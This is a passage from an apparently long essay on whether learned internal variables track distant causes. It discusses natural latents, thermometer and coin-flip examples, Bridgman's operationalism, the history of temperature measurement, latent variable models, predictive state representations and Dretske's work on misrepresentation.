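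The first reading fails both conditions. If it is "warm", the third is "warm" with probability 0.82, but this rises to 0.89 if the second is also "warm", so the second and third readings share information that the first does not contain. The first reading is not redundant either, because the second thermometer disagrees with it 18 per cent of the time.

The full list of readings mediates trivially, since a learner that has it already knows every reading. But it contains each thermometer's private errors, which a learner cannot recover from the other thermometers. A learner can recover a constant from any reading, but a constant explains none of the 0.73 bits that the readings share.

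The true temperature mediates exactly because the errors are independent. It is only approximately redundant, since a single reading has a ten per cent chance of being wrong, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the temperature. The majority vote of the three readings, which a pooling learner could compute, does about as well, with a mediation error of 0.04 and a redundancy error of 0.44.

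With only two thermometers, the first reading, X₁, would pass the mediation test. Once a learner knows X₁, X₂ adds no information about it, so the two are trivially independent given X₁. For the same reason, one of two readings could be mistaken for the hidden variable in the one-factor model. The redundancy condition rules out X₁ because the second thermometer can't reproduce the first one's errors.

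If the thermometers are right 99 times in a hundred, the temperature's redundancy error falls to 0.08 bits. The first reading's errors also fall, to 0.04 bits for mediation and 0.14 for redundancy, because the reading nearly always matches the temperature. If the thermometers were perfect, the copying learner's state would be an exact natural latent. The two conditions therefore can't distinguish an abstraction from a single-measurement feature by themselves, since they concern only how a variable relates to the observations while the instruments work. Redundancy means that if one instrument fails, the others could still supply the same value, provided the learner used them.

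### Why a mediator determines a redundant variable

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem is about two latents, Λ and Λ′, over the same observations. If Λ mediates and Λ′ is redundant, then Λ′ is a function of Λ.

When both conditions hold exactly, redundancy gives Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). By mediation, once Λ is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). Two quantities that are independent and always equal cannot vary, so each value of Λ determines a single value of Λ′.

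The approximate case follows the same idea. The uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ splits into the part that X₁ would remove and the part that would remain:

H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′; X₁|Λ) + H(Λ′|Λ, X₁).

The second term is at most the redundancy error ε_red, because X₁ nearly determines Λ′ on its own. For the first term, X₂ also nearly determines Λ′, so X₁ can tell us little more about Λ′ than it tells us about X₂:

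I(Λ′; X₁|Λ) ≤ I(X₂; X₁|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₂) ≤ ε_med + ε_red,

where ε_med is the mediation error. Adding the two terms gives

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

Suppose two learners, Alice and Bob, assign the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂ and agree on how to divide their observations into these two parts. They may disagree about everything else. Each uses a latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂ according to that learner's own model. If Alice's latent is also redundant, then by the theorem it is a function of Bob's. She can be sure of this without knowing anything about Bob's latent.

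Redundancy is also necessary for the guarantee. Bob can use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since either of two observations always mediates between them. If Alice's latent has to be a function of whatever Bob uses, it must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. This half of the result assumes that Alice's latent mediates. Otherwise she could choose a constant, which is a function of anything.

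The theorem guarantees that Bob's latent determines Alice's, but not the reverse unless both latents are natural. If Bob stores the full list of readings, Alice's variable is a function of that list, but he may never have computed it. The function could also be very complicated, so the theorem does not show that Bob holds the variable in a usable format or that he uses it.

Wentworth and Lorell give reasons to expect that many learners will use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, because every other mediator determines it. A system that predicts some observations from others through a narrow channel should therefore tend to carry it. It is also the largest redundant variable, so a system that has to cope with losing individual inputs should tend to track it. These arguments are plausible, but they are not part of the theorem, and the second applies only if the learner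 had some reason to prepare for broken instruments.

### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell's worked example shows how the errors shrink with more data. Carol has a coin whose bias, the probability of heads, is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which is the majority result, then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority result of the first batch is approximately redundant, because the first batch determines it completely and the second leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from nearly fair coins. A batch of 1,000 flips locates the bias to within roughly 1/√1000, or about 0.03. About six per cent of possible biases lie within 0.03 of one half, and for those the second batch leaves close to a full bit of uncertainty.

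By the theorem, the bias determines the majority result to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Tracking the two redundancy errors separately tightens this bound to 0.058 bits, since one of the errors is zero.

The same calculation for other batch sizes, with a bell-curve approximation for the larger ones, gives:

| Flips in each batch | Uncertainty about the first majority, given the second batch |
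|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 bits |
| 100 | 0.18 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.058 bits |
| 10,000 | 0.018 bits |
| 100,000 | 0.006 bits |

With one flip per batch, the second batch provides almost no information about the first. For larger batches, using a hundred times as many flips reduces the error about tenfold.

The majority result is not a natural latent, though, because it does not mediate between the batches. A coin with a bias of 0.9 gives around 900 heads in each batch, and knowing only that both had more heads than tails does not account for this agreement.

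The bias itself does mediate, but its redundancy error stays at half a bit however large the batches are. The bias can take infinitely many values, so no finite batch determines it exactly, and we have to use the stochastic version of the condition. A second batch of equal size narrows the estimate of the bias by a factor of √2, which provides half a bit of information. The information that the two batches share grows from about 3.9 bits with 1,000 flips each to 7.2 bits with 100,000, so the error becomes a smaller proportion of it. Two large batches will agree on only the first few decimal places of the bias.

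### When observations fall short of the variable

Exact natural latents exist only when some combinations of observations are impossible. If every value of X₁ could occur with every value of X₂, then f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) would have to hold for every pair, so both functions would be constant. A constant mediates only if the observations are independent. In the typical exact case, the possible combinations fall into separate blocks. *A visual guide to natural latents* uses two variables with ten values each that are always both in the lower five or both in the upper five. Which half they are in is a one-bit natural latent. Real thermometers do not produce such blocks, because every pair of readings has some small chance of occurring.

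Information theorists met this problem in the 1970s. Péter Gács and János Körner measured what two variables share by the largest quantity that can be computed from either one alone, but this measure is zero for most pairs. Aaron Wyner's common information is based on mediation instead. *Information-theoretic approximations of the nonnegative rank* defines it as the least information a third variable can carry about the two while making them independent. The two measures are equal when an exact natural latent exists and differ otherwise. Wentworth and Lorell reply that their theorem tolerates small errors. This is a good reply for the coin's majority result, where the errors are small, but it is weaker for the temperature with three poor thermometers, because the bound there is 2 × 0.47 = 0.94 bits and the temperature had only one bit of uncertainty to begin with.

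Critics also object that typical sensors rarely determine the things people care about. The stochastic version of redundancy is meant to help with this problem. A reader's comment on Wentworth and Lorell's post *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gives the example of a mirror that fogs up and skin that gets goose pimples, both depending on the temperature. If both change at about the same temperature, then once we know whether the mirror is foggy, checking the skin adds almost no information about the temperature. From either observation alone, we can learn which side of that point the temperature is on, but not the exact temperature.

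Wentworth and Lorell wanted to show that such a coarser variable always exists, so that any approximate stochastic natural latent comes with an approximate deterministic one. They published a proof in 2025, but Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen reported a fatal flaw in it in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026). In August 2026, Lorell proved the result in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, with the help of AI models and the proof-checking language Lean. The sum of the deterministic errors is at most a constant times the sum of the stochastic errors. The constant was originally 1,771, and other contributors soon reduced it to 96. With a constant of 96, a total stochastic error of 0.01 bits still only guarantees a total deterministic error of at most 0.96 bits. Numerical experiments suggest that the best possible constant is close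 to 2, which would make the result far more useful.

Under the theorem, a learner still recovers only the coarse variable, such as foggy or clear, and not the temperature in degrees. To recover more, it needs more informative observations. It can sometimes get these by grouping many weak observations, as Carol did with her flips, if the variable stays the same throughout and the errors within a group are not all in the same direction.

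Another problem occurs when only some of the observations share a cause. If sunlight again disturbs the first two thermometers but not the third, any mediator must include the sunlight. But the sunlight cannot be inferred from the third thermometer, so no single variable meets both conditions.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation allows a separate latent for each subset of the observations, here one for the temperature behind all three readings and one for the sunlight behind two. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) shows that natural latents are the special case with a single shared latent. The guarantee for the other latents is weaker, because Alice's sunlight variable would be a function of Bob's sunlight and temperature variables together, but not necessarily of his sunlight variable alone. The exact theory also requires very informative instruments,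 since the first thermometer alone would have to reveal both the temperature and the sunlight.

### When the learners disagree slightly

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make identical predictions about the observations. Real learners never agree perfectly, and Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives an example in which the guarantee fails.

A million random bits go into a channel and a million bits come out. Alice is nearly certain that the channel works and the output equals the input, while Bob is nearly certain that it is broken and the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion. Alice's natural latent is the million-bit message, but Bob's is a constant because he expects the input and output to share nothing. Both latents satisfy the conditions to within about a billionth of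 a bit. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, is about 50 bits between Alice's and Bob's distributions, yet their latents differ by a million bits.

One reply is that Alice and Bob do not nearly agree. Fifty bits is the surprise of fifty heads in a row from a fair coin, and their beliefs about the channel are incompatible, so it is reasonable for them to summarise it differently. But fifty bits of evidence is also easy to get. If Bob compared just over fifty input bits with the output and found that they all matched, he would favour Alice's view, and his natural latent would change from a constant to the whole message. A sensor that gets stuck causes the same kind of change in reverse, from sharing the temperature with the mercury thermometer to sharing nothing with it.

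Wentworth and Lorell also offer a partial fix, which is to construct a latent by redrawing each observation from its distribution given all the others. In the channel example, the latents Alice and Bob construct this way still differ by about a million bits, but what a given value implies about the observations differs by only about a hundred bits on average. They prove a general bound for this construction, though it gets worse as the number of observations grows.

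### Natural summaries and the choice of observations

The theorem is part of a larger programme around Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, the information about a system that matters far away from it fits into a short summary, these summaries are mostly the concepts that people already use, and many different kinds of learner will arrive at them.

Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is a gas that has settled to an even temperature. Any small region contains enough molecules to estimate the temperature precisely, and the detailed motions in distant regions are approximately independent once the temperature is known. Temperature is therefore an approximate natural latent over the regions, and this seems to depend more on the gas than on any particular mind.

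Critics of the hypothesis object that redundancy depends on the choice of regions. The speed of a single molecule provides very little information about the temperature, so redundancy fails badly for a learner that observes only single molecules. Critics also doubt the evidence from trained neural networks, which sometimes develop similar internal representations, because the similarity could come from shared data. The networks learn from photographs and texts that people made, at a human scale and about things that interest people.

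The theorem is compatible with this criticism, because it applies only to learners that already share observations and a way of dividing them. *A visual guide to natural latents* likewise calls a latent natural only relative to a dataset. If someone painted all the tulips blue, the best model of the flowers would have to change. But the criticism does count against the hypothesis's third claim, because we would expect learners with similar data to form similar summaries whether or not those summaries are natural in any wider sense. Comparing learners that have different sensors and work at different scales would test the claim better.

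## Whether there is a variable beyond its tests

So far, everything we know about the hidden variable has come from readings, and even a natural latent is natural only relative to a chosen set of them. A sceptic could conclude that the variable is nothing beyond its readings, and that "temperature" is just a name for what thermometers show. If so, an abstraction would be no different from a single-measurement feature, because a reading cannot differ from a variable that consists of that reading.

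### Bridgman's operations

The American physicist Percy Bridgman put this view forward in 1927. He wrote that a concept means nothing more than a set of operations, such as laying a ruler along a table, a position now called operationalism. His reasons were practical. According to Hasok Chang's *Operationalism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009), Bridgman created pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had reached before, and all the existing gauges broke down, so he had to invent new ones with no independent way to find out what the pressure was. Einstein's work on simultaneity also impressed him. Physicists had thought they knew what it meant for two distant events to happen at once, until Einstein asked how anyone would establish it.

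Bridgman's main example was length. People measure a table with a ruler, the distance to the Moon by timing a beam of light, and the distance to remote stars by much more indirect reasoning. He held that these are strictly different concepts. Scientists could use one name for them if the methods gave the same numbers wherever their ranges overlapped, but he considered this a convenience that might one day fail.

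At its best, operationalism is a warning against using a familiar word outside the range where anyone has compared the methods for measuring what it names. The warning applies to the copying learner, which kept relying on the electronic reading after the sensor stuck.

Strict operationalism implies that a mercury thermometer and an electronic sensor measure two different quantities, because they involve different operations. Green, in *Operationism again*, traces this objection to L. J. Russell in 1928 and considers it decisive. Carl Hempel added that science would end up with endless concepts of temperature and no simple account of anything. A method that defines its own quantity also cannot be wrong about it. When the sensor stuck at 35, the "sensor temperature" was 35, and the copying learner followed it perfectly. A strict operationalist can say only that two quantities used to agree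 and now do not. This is consistent, but it doesn't explain why they ever agreed, or why we should repair the sensor rather than the mercury thermometer.

Bridgman did not hold the strict view consistently. He later admitted that his slogan went too far when taken out of context, and he allowed that two operations might measure the same aspect of reality, provided someone demonstrated it. He considered an invented quantity physically real if we can detect it through operations other than those that define it. Stress inside a solid meets this criterion, because physicists define it through the forces on the solid's surface but can also detect it in how the solid deforms and eventually breaks. He denied that an electric field was real because he thought we can detect it only through the force on a charge, which is how physicists define it. Most physicists disagreed with him about the field,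 but his criterion is close to Wimsatt's robustness, and it distinguishes a variable with several independent measurements from one with a single measurement.

### Correcting thermometers without a standard

The history of temperature shows how scientists can find fault with an instrument when they have nothing better to check it against. According to NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on Chang's 2004 book of the same name, thermometers containing different liquids disagreed even when all were calibrated at the freezing and boiling points of water. When the mercury thermometer read 50, the alcohol one read 44 and the water one read 26.

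Chang calls the underlying difficulty the problem of nomic measurement. To infer the temperature X from the height Y of a liquid, we need a law X = f(Y). To test the law, we need to know X, and we can find X only with a thermometer.

In 1772, Jean-André De Luc tried to get around this by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water. On his scale, which ran from 0 to 80, the mixture should have been at 40. The mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so he chose mercury. But he had assumed that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by each degree. John Dalton rejected the assumption, and nobody could check it without a trustworthy thermometer.

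In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault required only that thermometers of one type agree with each other in the same conditions, which he called comparability. This requirement assumes little more than that a thing has one temperature at a time. Mercury thermometers failed this test at high temperatures because their readings depended on the glass. When an air thermometer read 350 °C, a mercury thermometer made of one kind of crystal glass read 360.5 °C and one made of ordinary glass read 354 °C. Two air thermometers filled with air at different densities agreed to within 0.3 degrees up to about 340 °C.

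Regnault could therefore reject mercury for high temperatures without knowing any true temperature. His result supported air thermometers less strongly, since instruments of one type can share an error. When he compared air with another gas, the readings differed by almost three degrees near 320 °C. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* notes that there was no final proof, because someone could always think of another condition to vary.

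His air thermometer even contained mercury thermometers, which he used to correct for the air in its thin tubes. This was acceptable because the correction was small, so a moderate error in it made little difference. Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. The HPS Podcast summarises it as starting from an imperfect position and using the results to correct that position.

The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured kiln heat beyond the range of every existing thermometer by how much pieces of clay shrank. When he converted his scale to ordinary degrees, his air furnace came out at 21,877 °F. The chemist John Daniell objected that silver melts soon after it glows bright red, whereas Wedgwood's figures put its melting point several times higher than red heat. Strict operationalism would rule out this objection, since on that view the clay scale defined its own quantity. According to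 the NYU notes, Chang concluded that the critics' own methods were each as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was that they agreed with each other.

This history is good evidence that temperature is more than any single thermometer's reading, but weaker evidence that it is more than all the thermometers, furnaces and melting metals taken together.

### Shorthand and surplus meaning

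The psychologists MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) distinguished intervening variables from hypothetical constructs, and their distinction makes the remaining question more precise. An intervening variable is shorthand for a relation between observed quantities. The electrical resistance of a wire, for example, summarises how much current flows at a given voltage. If that relation holds, the wire has that resistance, because the claim means nothing more. A hypothetical construct, such as the electron, is something unobserved that is supposed to exist, so a claim about it could be false even if all the observed regularities held. For example, the theory that a gas consists of moving particles could be false even if the gas's pressure and volume varied exactly as the theory predicts. MacCorquodale and Meehl call what such a theory claims beyond the observed regularities its surplus meaning.

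"The room is at 20 degrees" has surplus meaning that "the median of the three readings is 20" lacks, because the median can be 20 in a colder room. An internal state can misrepresent the temperature only if "temperature" means the room's actual temperature rather than the median reading.

A shorthand term can still be risky when it has several definitions. Scientists can measure an electric current by the silver it deposits or by how far it deflects a needle. MacCorquodale and Meehl point out that no definition guarantees that the two measurements will agree, so anyone who uses one word for both is making a factual claim that they do. They also warn against turning shorthand into a construct without saying so. Freud's "libido" could start as a general name for sexual needs and end up as something that flows and gets dammed up.

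### What a latent variable model assumes

Borsboom and colleagues argue that psychologists who use latent variable models are committed to realism, the view that the variable exists independently of the measurements. In the one-factor model, different sets of questions can measure the same variable, which a strict operationalist has to deny. Users of the model also estimate each person's value, and an estimate can be too high or too low only if there is a true value. Someone who thinks that researchers construct the variable from the answers has no obvious reason to choose a model in which the variable produces the answers.

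The mathematics supports part of this argument. L cannot be the average of the three readings, as an operationalist might say, because the model requires the readings to be independent given L, and they remain dependent once their average is known. In *Latent variables*, Borsboom (2009) makes a related criticism of the "true score" in classical test theory. The true score is an operationalist concept, so it can represent a psychological attribute only if the test defines that attribute.

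Hood (2008), in *Latent Variable Realism in Psychometrics*, agrees that testing practice treats abilities as real, whatever philosophy the testers profess. But according to Peterson's *Methodological empiricism and the choice of measurement models in social sciences*, Hood later argued that choosing a latent variable model doesn't necessarily commit anyone to the variable's existence. I think Borsboom and colleagues are right about what the model means when taken literally, but an empiricist can use it as if L existed and judge it by its predictions, and the tetrad tests showed that a good fit establishes little.

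It is also unclear what the variable causes. Borsboom and colleagues allow that differences in intelligence could cause differences in test scores between people even if intelligence is not a cause within any one person. *What is causal about individual differences?* (Borsboom, 2017) responds to Naftali Weinberger's objection that any such cause must also work within a person. Temperature avoids this problem because heating a single room raises all three readings.

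### Variables that the readings compose

Heating the room illustrates a reflective model, in which the variable causes the readings. Holding a match to one thermometer raises its reading without warming the room. In a formative model, the readings make up the variable. The standard example in *Formative and Reflective Models* is socioeconomic status, with education, occupational prestige, income and neighbourhood as its components. A pay rise increases a person's status on this index but doesn't give them more schooling.

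Statistical fit cannot distinguish the two kinds of model, because it depends only on associations. Borsboom (2006) warns that psychologists often use principal component analysis, which compresses many scores into a few weighted sums, and then treat the sums as causes of the scores, even though the scores determine the sums. Similarly, when a neural network compresses its inputs, the result could be a composite of its measurements even if it is short and useful.

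The strict definition of abstraction is hard to apply to formative variables. Suppose a person scores 1 for education, 1 for occupation and −2 for income on a standard scale, and the index is the average, 0. The pooling learner's method would take the median, 1, and discard the low income as if it came from a broken instrument. But low income is part of what the index measures, so the median is wrong. The index also fails the redundancy condition for a natural latent, because one component cannot substitute for the others.

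Abstraction still makes sense for each component. A learner could find out a person's income from a tax return, a bank statement or the person's own answer. If the learner's state follows the actual income even when the person lies about it, that state is an abstraction of income. The learner can then combine income with the other components, but the combination is a definition that someone chose. The choice matters more if something in the world depends on the total alone, such as a scholarship that goes to everyone below a fixed score.

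Many variables may fit neither model. *Constructed Measures and Causal Inference* argues that data on psychological and social constructs will often violate the implications of both.

### A state made of predictions

Designers of learning systems have their own version of operationalism. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a standard model of a world that the learner cannot fully observe. It posits hidden states and gives probabilities for how the learner's actions change them and what the learner then observes. The learner keeps a belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given everything it has done and observed. In 2001, Littman, Sutton and Singh showed in *Predictive Representations of State* how to model such a world without hidden states.

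A test in their sense is a possible experiment, made up of a sequence of actions and the observations that might follow. The prediction for a test is the probability of those observations if the learner takes those actions. A core set is a set of tests whose predictions are enough to calculate the prediction for every other test, whatever has happened so far. The list of current predictions for a core set is a predictive state representation, or PSR. In a linear PSR with q core tests, the prediction for any test t after a history h is a weighted sum,

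P(t | h) = m₁p₁(h) + m₂p₂(h) + … + m_q p_q(h),

where the weights depend on the test but not on the history.

Littman and colleagues use an example with five hidden positions, but three are enough to show how it works. A box contains a slider that the learner never sees. A "float" button moves the slider one step left or right with equal probability, except that the slider stays in place if the step would take it past either end. A "reset" button moves the slider to the right-hand end, and a light flashes only if the slider was already there.

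Three tests check whether a flash follows when the learner presses reset now, after one more float, or after two more. The predictions for these tests are p₀, p₁ and p₂.

| Floats since the last reset | p₀ | p₁ | p₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.344 |

These three tests are a core set. For example, the chance of a flash after three more floats is always

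p₃ = p₂ + 0.25p₁ − 0.25p₀.

Just after a reset, this gives 0.5 + 0.125 − 0.25 = 0.375, which matches p₀ in the last row. The learner can also update the list without referring to the slider. After a float, p₁, p₂ and p₃ become the new p₀, p₁ and p₂. After a reset, the list returns to 1, 0.5, 0.5.

Three tests are enough because there are three hidden positions. Each test has a probability from each position, which gives a row of three numbers. At most three rows can be linearly independent, so every other test's row is a weighted sum of those rows, and the same weights give its prediction from the predictions for those tests. Littman and colleagues prove in this way that a linear PSR never needs more tests than the smallest POMDP has hidden states. They hoped that predictions would also be easier to learn from data than hidden states, but left that to later work.

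### Abstraction or list?

There is a good case for calling the three predictions an abstraction. They contain the same information as the belief state, which a researcher could decode from them with a simple formula. The slider is at the right-hand end with probability p₀, in the middle with probability 2p₁ − p₀ and at the left with probability 1 − 2p₁. The list of predictions also discards the details of the learner's history, because any two histories with the same predictions lead to the same list.

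One could call it a well-organised list of measurements because all three tests depend on one light. Suppose the bulb burns out and the learner presses reset twice. The list assigns probability 1 to a flash on the second press. When no flash comes, the update rule must divide by the probability of that outcome, which is zero, so the list cannot be updated. By the standard of the broken sensor, this is a single-measurement feature.

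But a POMDP with three hidden positions and a bulb that never fails would break down in the same way, so positing a slider isn't enough. The model also needs a second source of evidence about the slider's position. Suppose a bell also rings on reset whenever the slider is already at the right-hand end, and the model allows for a dead bulb. There are now six hidden states, so at most six core tests are needed. If the bell rings and the light stays dark, the predictions for the light fall to zero while those for the bell continue as before. The list of predictions still tracks the slider after the bulb fails, so it is an abstraction in the strict sense, even though nothing in it refers to a slider.

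So a PSR can be either, depending on which tests it includes and which failures its model allows for. Believing in a slider still has one advantage when a new kind of measurement becomes available. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) noted that a psychological interpretation of test scores lets a clinician predict performance on criteria not yet used to validate the test. Similarly, if someone cut a window in the box, a person who believed in the slider could guess what would be visible through it. The PSR can't predict the view until the learner has looked through the window a number of times. But if the view depends only on the slider's position, the learner needs no new core tests and has to learn only three weights for each thing it might see.

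## Why many routes to one state may make it about the distant cause

A list of predictions can track a hidden slider without referring to it. An animal has no designer to declare what its inner states stand for, so philosophers have tried to explain a state's content, meaning what it is about, by its causes, functions and uses. In his 1986 essay *Misrepresentation*, Fred Dretske proposed that a state can come to be about a distant object when the animal has more than one route from the object to the state.

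### A worm or the image of a worm

Toads have a cluster of cells in the midbrain, the T5(2) cells, that fire when a worm is in view. A worm sets off these cells only by casting a worm-shaped image on the retina, and the image sets them off just as reliably. Yet we naturally take their activity to mean "worm". Philosophers call things out in the world, like the worm, distal, and things at the animal's surface, like the image, proximal. The distality problem is to explain why the toad's state is about the worm and not the image.

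Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, begins with the crudest theory, on which a state means whatever reliably causes it. That theory does not determine whether the state means the worm or the image. Most philosophers who work on the problem therefore appeal to functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, a thing's function is what natural selection, or a similar process such as learning, favoured it for doing. On one such theory, a state is about worms if some mechanism has the function of producing it in response to worms. This allows for error, since a mechanism can fail to perform its function, and a toad that snaps at a twig can be in a state that means "worm". But the same mechanism also has the function of responding to worm-shaped images, because that is how it responds to worms.

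Choosing the strongest correlation makes this problem worse. Suppose the cells fire a hundred times, 98 times with a worm-shaped image on the retina and 85 times with a worm in front of the toad. The firing correlates better with the image than with the worm, and would probably correlate even better with activity in the optic nerve. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, argue that theories of this kind generally make the state about something too close to the animal. These theories also make content depend on how common things are. Drone flies are harmless insects that look like honeybees. Suppose either insect is equally likely to put a predator into its avoidance state when the predator meets one, and 60 per cent of those it meets are drone flies. The state's most probable cause is then a drone fly. But if the state meant "drone fly", we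 couldn't explain why the predator leaves a harmless meal alone.

### The bacterium with one route

Dretske's example of a system with a single route was a marine bacterium with tiny magnets inside it. *Naturalizing Semantics* (Slater, 1990) examines the example in detail. The magnets line the bacterium up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downwards, so the bacterium swims down, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill it. Someone with a bar magnet can lead it to the surface, where it dies.

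The state of the bacterium's magnets misrepresented its surroundings if it meant "oxygen-free water this way", but was accurate throughout if it meant "the magnetic field here points this way". Dretske concluded that nothing in so simple an organism provides a principled way to decide between these two meanings.

Slater thinks Dretske gave up too early. Bacteria have these magnets because the direction of the magnetic field correlated with the direction of safe water. If the two had been unrelated, there would be no reason to think the mechanism would have evolved. Dretske considered a similar case in fruit flies, which find humid places with a light sensor because dark places tend to be humid. He accepted that the sensor has the function of getting the fly to humid places, but held that it does this by indicating light, and that nothing in the fly needs to have the function of indicating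 humidity. Slater and Dretske agree about why the mechanism exists but disagree about whether that reason determines what its states mean.

### Two routes from one snake

Now take a kangaroo rat that can detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound. Call the snake F, its image on the retina S₁ and the sound of the rattle at the ear S₂. Either S₁ or S₂ is enough on its own to put the rat into a state R, which makes it flee. Dretske's argument then runs roughly as follows:

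1. R has the function of enabling the rat to detect something among its causes.
2. R is not about the image S₁, because the rattle produces R without any image.
3. R is not about the rattle S₂, because the image produces R without any rattle.
4. The snake F lies behind both.
5. So the only choice that is not arbitrary is that R is about F.

Considering the alternative makes the second and third steps easier to accept. If R meant "snake-shaped image", the rat would be in error every time it heard a real snake in the dark and got away. The conclusion also allows R to be false, which the bacterium's state could not be. If someone plays a recorded rattle with no snake nearby, the rat enters R, and R is false.

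Both routes can belong to the same sense. Dretske allowed for a single sense that picks up several signs of the same thing, and in a 1981 book he had already described a system that "ignores the particular messenger" and responds to what the messenger delivers.

### The image or the rattle

The main objection is that R could be about "S₁ or S₂". On this reading, the recorded rattle causes no error, because there was a rattle at the ear. More routes do not help, since each only adds an item to the list of alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* credits Jerry Fodor with the best-known version of this difficulty, the disjunction problem. If both dogs and blows to the head cause a state, a causal theory has to explain why the state means "dog" and not "dog or blow to the head".

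Dretske replied that some animals can learn new signs. If a rat repeatedly smells a snake shortly before seeing one, the smell may come to produce R too. Last month only an image or a rattle produced R, and now the smell does as well. Another rat may also have learned to respond to a rustle in the grass. If R has one meaning throughout the rat's life, that meaning can't be a list of signs, because the list keeps changing while the signs on it are still signs of a snake.

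Garson names Barry Loewer, Daniel Dennett and Karen Neander among the philosophers who have disputed details of this reply. One weak point is its assumption that R has a single meaning throughout, since a critic can say that R meant "image or rattle" last month and means something else now. Dretske himself spoke as if R had both a changing meaning and a constant one, so he needed to give a reason for preferring the constant one.

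Slater takes this further with the example of a rat that could have learned new signs but, having led a sheltered life, never did. If the requirement is that the meaning could not have changed, the rat's list fails, but it is odd that an ability the rat has never used determines what R means today. If the requirement is only that the meaning has not changed, the list passes, and the ability to learn makes no difference.

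Her other objection is that animals can learn false signs. They learn to avoid harmless foods that they happened to eat before falling ill, and a rat could learn signs that have nothing to do with snakes. If it learned enough of them, R would no longer correlate with snakes at all. Dretske avoided this by counting something as learning only if the new sign really indicates F. Slater calls a creature that learns only in this way a Perfect Learner, and points out that real animals are not like that.

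The reply also leaves out animals whose responses are fixed from birth. It could be extended to them, because natural selection adds and removes signs over many generations, so a species has an open list even if no individual does. That seems reasonable, but it makes the meaning of an animal's state depend on changes in its ancestors, and a critic who doubted the appeal to one rat's past will find this no more convincing.

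Garson's repair is to look at the function of the learning mechanism instead of the history of the list. Kangaroo rats, as a species, have a mechanism whose function is to produce R in response to whatever signs the learning mechanism recruits, rather than to a fixed set such as images and rattles. If content follows function, R does not mean "image or rattle" in any rat at any time. This solves the problem of the sheltered rat, since its mechanism has the same function as every other rat's. It should also help with false signs, because a mechanism that recruits a bad sign can be failing at its function without that function having changed.

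However, the repair does not rule out "one of the signs that my learning mechanism has recruited," a description that is open-ended but still refers to something at the rat's surface. To rule it out, we have to explain that recruiting these signs was useful because they were correlated with snakes. So the repair needs an account of why the mechanism succeeds, and such an account might also work for an animal with only one route.

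### Where the routes fork and where they merge

The two-route argument rules out only causes that lie on one route and not the other. The signals from the rat's eyes and ears have to merge somewhere in its brain before they produce R, so activity at the merging point comes before R whichever sense the rat uses. The egg that the snake hatched from is an earlier cause of both the image and the rattle. The five steps exclude neither the merging point nor the egg.

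An example in Stich's *Building Belief* (1990), aimed at a later version of Dretske's theory, shows how many candidates can remain. An experimenter closes switch A, which turns on a light in a rat's box and also closes switch B. While B is closed, pressing a bar delivers food. The rat learns to press when the light is on. Its inner state then indicates that the light is on, that A is closed, that B is closed and that pressing will bring food, and Stich could not see how the notion of function picks out one of these. Suppose we add a buzzer that A also turns on, and the rat learns to respond to either signal. The state no longer indicates that the light is on, because the buzzer can trigger it when the bulb has failed, but it still indicates the other three. A second route therefore rules out the candidate closest to the rat's senses without settling which of the others the state is about.

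Dan Lloyd tried to explain more with multiple routes, without relying on learning or function. In *Lloyd's Dialectical Theory of Representation*, Aizawa (1994) sets out Lloyd's three conditions using Squint, Lloyd's imaginary creature that needs to move forward when there is light ahead. Squint has two light sensors, and an inner signal r occurs only when both fire.

- **Multiple channels:** r depends on at least two inputs occurring together.
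- **Convergence:** some single event can set off all the inputs, and r represents whichever such event is most probable given r.
- **Uptake:** r can cause behaviour or a further representation.

The sensors' fields of view overlap in one region, so r is supposed to represent a light there. Two separate lights, each in view of only one sensor, would also produce r, and Lloyd counts this as an error. The arrangement also reduces false alarms. If each sensor independently misfires once in a hundred occasions, both misfire together only once in ten thousand.

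Aizawa's objections are strong. Given r, light on its way from the region to the sensors is at least as probable as a lamp in the region, because the lamp can act on Squint only through that light. Lloyd's rule therefore picks something too close to the animal, as the strongest correlation did for the toad. A second sensor with the same field of view as the first would satisfy the conditions without narrowing down anything. A row of dominoes can also satisfy all three conditions if one domino knocks over two, which must act together to knock over the next, which starts a motor. The falling dominoes carry information about the first one, but hardly anyone would say they represent it.

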